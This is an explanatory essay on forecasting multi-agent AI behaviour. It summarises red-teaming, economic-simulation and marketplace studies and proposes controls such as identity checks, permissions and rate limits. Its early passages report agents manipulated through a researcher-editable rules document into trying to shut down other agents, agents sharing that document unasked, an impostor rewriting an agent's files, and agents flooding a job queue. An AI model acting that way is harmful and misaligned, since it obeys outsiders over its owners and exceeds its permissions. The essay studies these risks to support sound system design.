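In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers used the agents for two weeks and tried to make them fail. Many failures required only one agent and one person, but some depended on contact between agents.

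In one case, a researcher who was not their owner told two agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), a small amount at under 7,000 a day. More surprisingly, they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, a project nobody had requested. An analyst who had inferred their goal from the researcher's instruction would not have predicted this project.

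In an earlier test, one of the same two agents miscounted the players. It saw its own messages in a shared channel, marked with its user ID, and concluded that a second copy of itself had written them. It began publishing its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy, and resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

A person outside the game can also change an agent's goals. One researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a set of rules in a document that the researcher could still edit, then added instructions to the document. The agent followed them by trying to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked. Someone reading a log of the two agents' messages wouldn't see who controlled the rules.

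Agents also helped each other. One taught another to download research papers, and when the method failed on the second agent's machine, they adapted it together. In another exchange, one agent warned the other that it was complying with a manipulative request, and they agreed on a safety policy.

Shapira and colleagues say that humans initiated most of the agents' actions. Their case studies show that such failures can happen, but not how often to expect them. The business magazine Inc. Russia describes a related problem at OpenAI, whose agents coordinated during cybersecurity evaluations in ways their developers had not planned for.

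### A town where prices barely moved

Agents with many possible actions may also do much less than a model predicts. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a Nepalese tourist district with 100 language-model agents and 762 businesses. The agents worked and shopped, and some owned a business whose prices and wages they could set. The researchers compared two-week runs averaging 0.5 tourist arrivals per simulated hour with runs averaging 6.

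| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | not significant |

An equilibrium model with owners who maximise profit would probably have predicted higher prices, and perhaps higher wages as businesses competed for staff. A fixed-background model that assumed prices would not change would have been right about more than 99% of the menu items.

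The agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times in roughly 28,000 tool calls per run. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the menus were partly rigid by design and that they can't separate the effect of this design from the owners' passivity. Also, only some of the 100 agents owned a business, so most of the 762 businesses probably had no agent who could change their prices. The result is therefore weak evidence that language-model owners ignore demand.

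Two other results are harder to attribute to the menus. When 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, they spent about 3–4% of the money by the end of the run, compared with 20–50% for human households in the studies that the paper cites. The agents' invitations to talk to each other also failed 97% of the time, mostly because the platform limited the number of conversations. The agents saw this reason thousands of times but did not measurably reduce their use of the invitation tool. An analyst who assumes that agents learn from their payoffs would have expected them to stop.

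Changing the model affected every outcome the researchers compared. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economic outcomes, but the researchers had only six matched pairs of runs and could have missed an effect. The correlation between agents' wealth ranks at the start and end was 0.96 after two weeks, 0.83 after twelve and 0.75 in the only 26-week run, so a two-week trial would have made the distribution of wealth look almost fixed.

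### Agents that trade on someone's behalf

Prices were much less rigid in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where agents bought and sold real possessions for 69 employees. In the version of the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. They negotiated in ordinary language, without a fixed bargaining procedure or human approval. But each turn was a chance to list an item, make an offer or close a deal, whereas an agent in the town could spend its turn on something unrelated to prices. This may explain part of the difference.

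Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two runs randomly gave some people the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, unlike the prompts in the pricing experiments. Knowing which model each side used would therefore have helped more in forecasting a seller's revenue than knowing the owners' bargaining instructions.

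People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The other side could therefore adapt more slowly than a best-response model predicts, because people who don't notice a loss have no reason to replace their agent.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market with much more definite rules. Agents for customers and businesses must register, and can then only search, send text messages, propose orders, pay or fetch new messages. The strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers when search worked ideally, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so responding fast gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage over making a better offer.

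An equilibrium model in which customers choose the best offer would not have predicted this bias. But the researchers could measure it because there were few actions and the platform recorded them. An analyst could then include the bias in a response function for the customers, and a restaurant's sales forecast should depend heavily on how quickly its agent replies.

### Could a larger game include every action?

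Game theory can in principle handle these cases. An analyst can add the missing players, let each action change what others can do, and give the agents goals that depend on what they learn. But every addition requires another input, and the forecast may depend entirely on one that nobody has measured.

Suppose each agent in a single round of the shared-capacity game can also try to block the other. Trying lowers the agent's own payoff by $c$, which includes effort, the risk of punishment and any reluctance from the model's training. If only one agent tries, it succeeds, takes the whole capacity for almost nothing and earns about $2-c$, while the other earns 0. If both try, each succeeds half the time and earns $1-c$ on average. If neither tries, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.50.

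| Cost of blocking | Equilibrium | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both try to block | Near 0 |
| Between 1 and 1.5 | One blocks and the other doesn't | Near 0 |
| Above 1.5 | Neither blocks | 1.00 |

In the middle range, the calculation doesn't determine which agent does the blocking, and in another equilibrium both agents decide at random whether to block. Past bids hardly help to estimate $c$. If no agent has blocked another, $c$ may be high, or the agents may not have discovered the option yet. A new model version could change $c$ even if the auction stays the same.

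The number of possible plans also grows very quickly. The agents in the simulated town had 19 tools, which allow about six trillion different sequences of ten calls, without counting the different messages an agent could write or prices it could set. An analyst who estimates a game by simulation can include only a few of these plans. Anyone could write down a game that includes the tournament after the migration experiment, but predicting the tournament would have required including it beforehand.

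An easier option is to forecast broad outcomes instead of actions. The four endings in Anthropic's experiment cover every episode, whatever the agents did, and the 98% for Mythos 5 is a usable forecast for another run of the same experiment. That figure is a count of outcomes and doesn't explain why the agents reached a truce, so it may not hold if the tasks, permissions or models change.

### Rules that make the game definite

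The owner of a shared system can instead restrict what the agents are able to do. This makes the analyst's lists more accurate, as long as the agents can't get around the restrictions.

Knowing who the players are requires a reliable way to identify them. In the live test, an agent checked the user ID and noticed that somebody in its usual channel had taken its owner's display name. In a new private channel, it accepted the same false name and let the impostor rewrite its files. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, but note that this works only on platforms with stable IDs. The threats that sustain cooperation in repeated games also depend on players being identifiable. Even with reliable IDs, one company may register several agents, so there may be more accounts than independent players.

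Permissions limit which actions agents can take. If they prevent both bidders from affecting each other's access, the blocking game becomes the ordinary bidding game again, and nobody needs to estimate $c$. Permissions wouldn't have resolved the migration conflict, however, because the three users would still have wanted different languages. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends that the system stop and return such conflicts to people, and that someone other than the agents check whether each user's task is complete.

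Rate limits restrict how often an agent can act. If 100 registered agents can each send one request a minute, a provider will receive at most 6,000 requests an hour, whatever the agents' goals. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue each sent up to 1,800 times as many requests as this limit would allow per agent. The limit on conversations in the simulated town shows that such a rule can work even if the agents don't learn from it, because the platform enforces it.

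An instruction in a prompt is a weaker restriction. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, it told some groups that one agent was the chief executive and that the rest should take assignments from it. This made little difference to the results. Anthropic doesn't describe any technical means for the chief executive to enforce its decisions.

Agreed protocols specify which messages and transactions are valid. Bansal and colleagues describe several that companies have introduced, including Google's Agent2Agent for messages between agents and its Agent Payment Protocol, which uses cryptographically signed authorisations. Their marketplace lists its permitted actions in a form that agents can read, so the owner can add one, such as a refund, without breaking existing agents. An analyst who models the marketplace as a game would then have to add the new action to the model.

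A protocol can limit the types of message agents can send without limiting what they agree to. One of the marketplace's five actions is sending free text, and in Anthropic's pricing experiment a private text channel was enough for sellers to fix minimum prices. An analyst who models only orders and payments would miss such an agreement.

Restrictions can also prevent useful behaviour. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents shared a forum and chose where to search. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately in assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the 266 were outside the assigned parts. Within those parts, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw, so much of the benefit seems to have come from letting the agents choose where to look.
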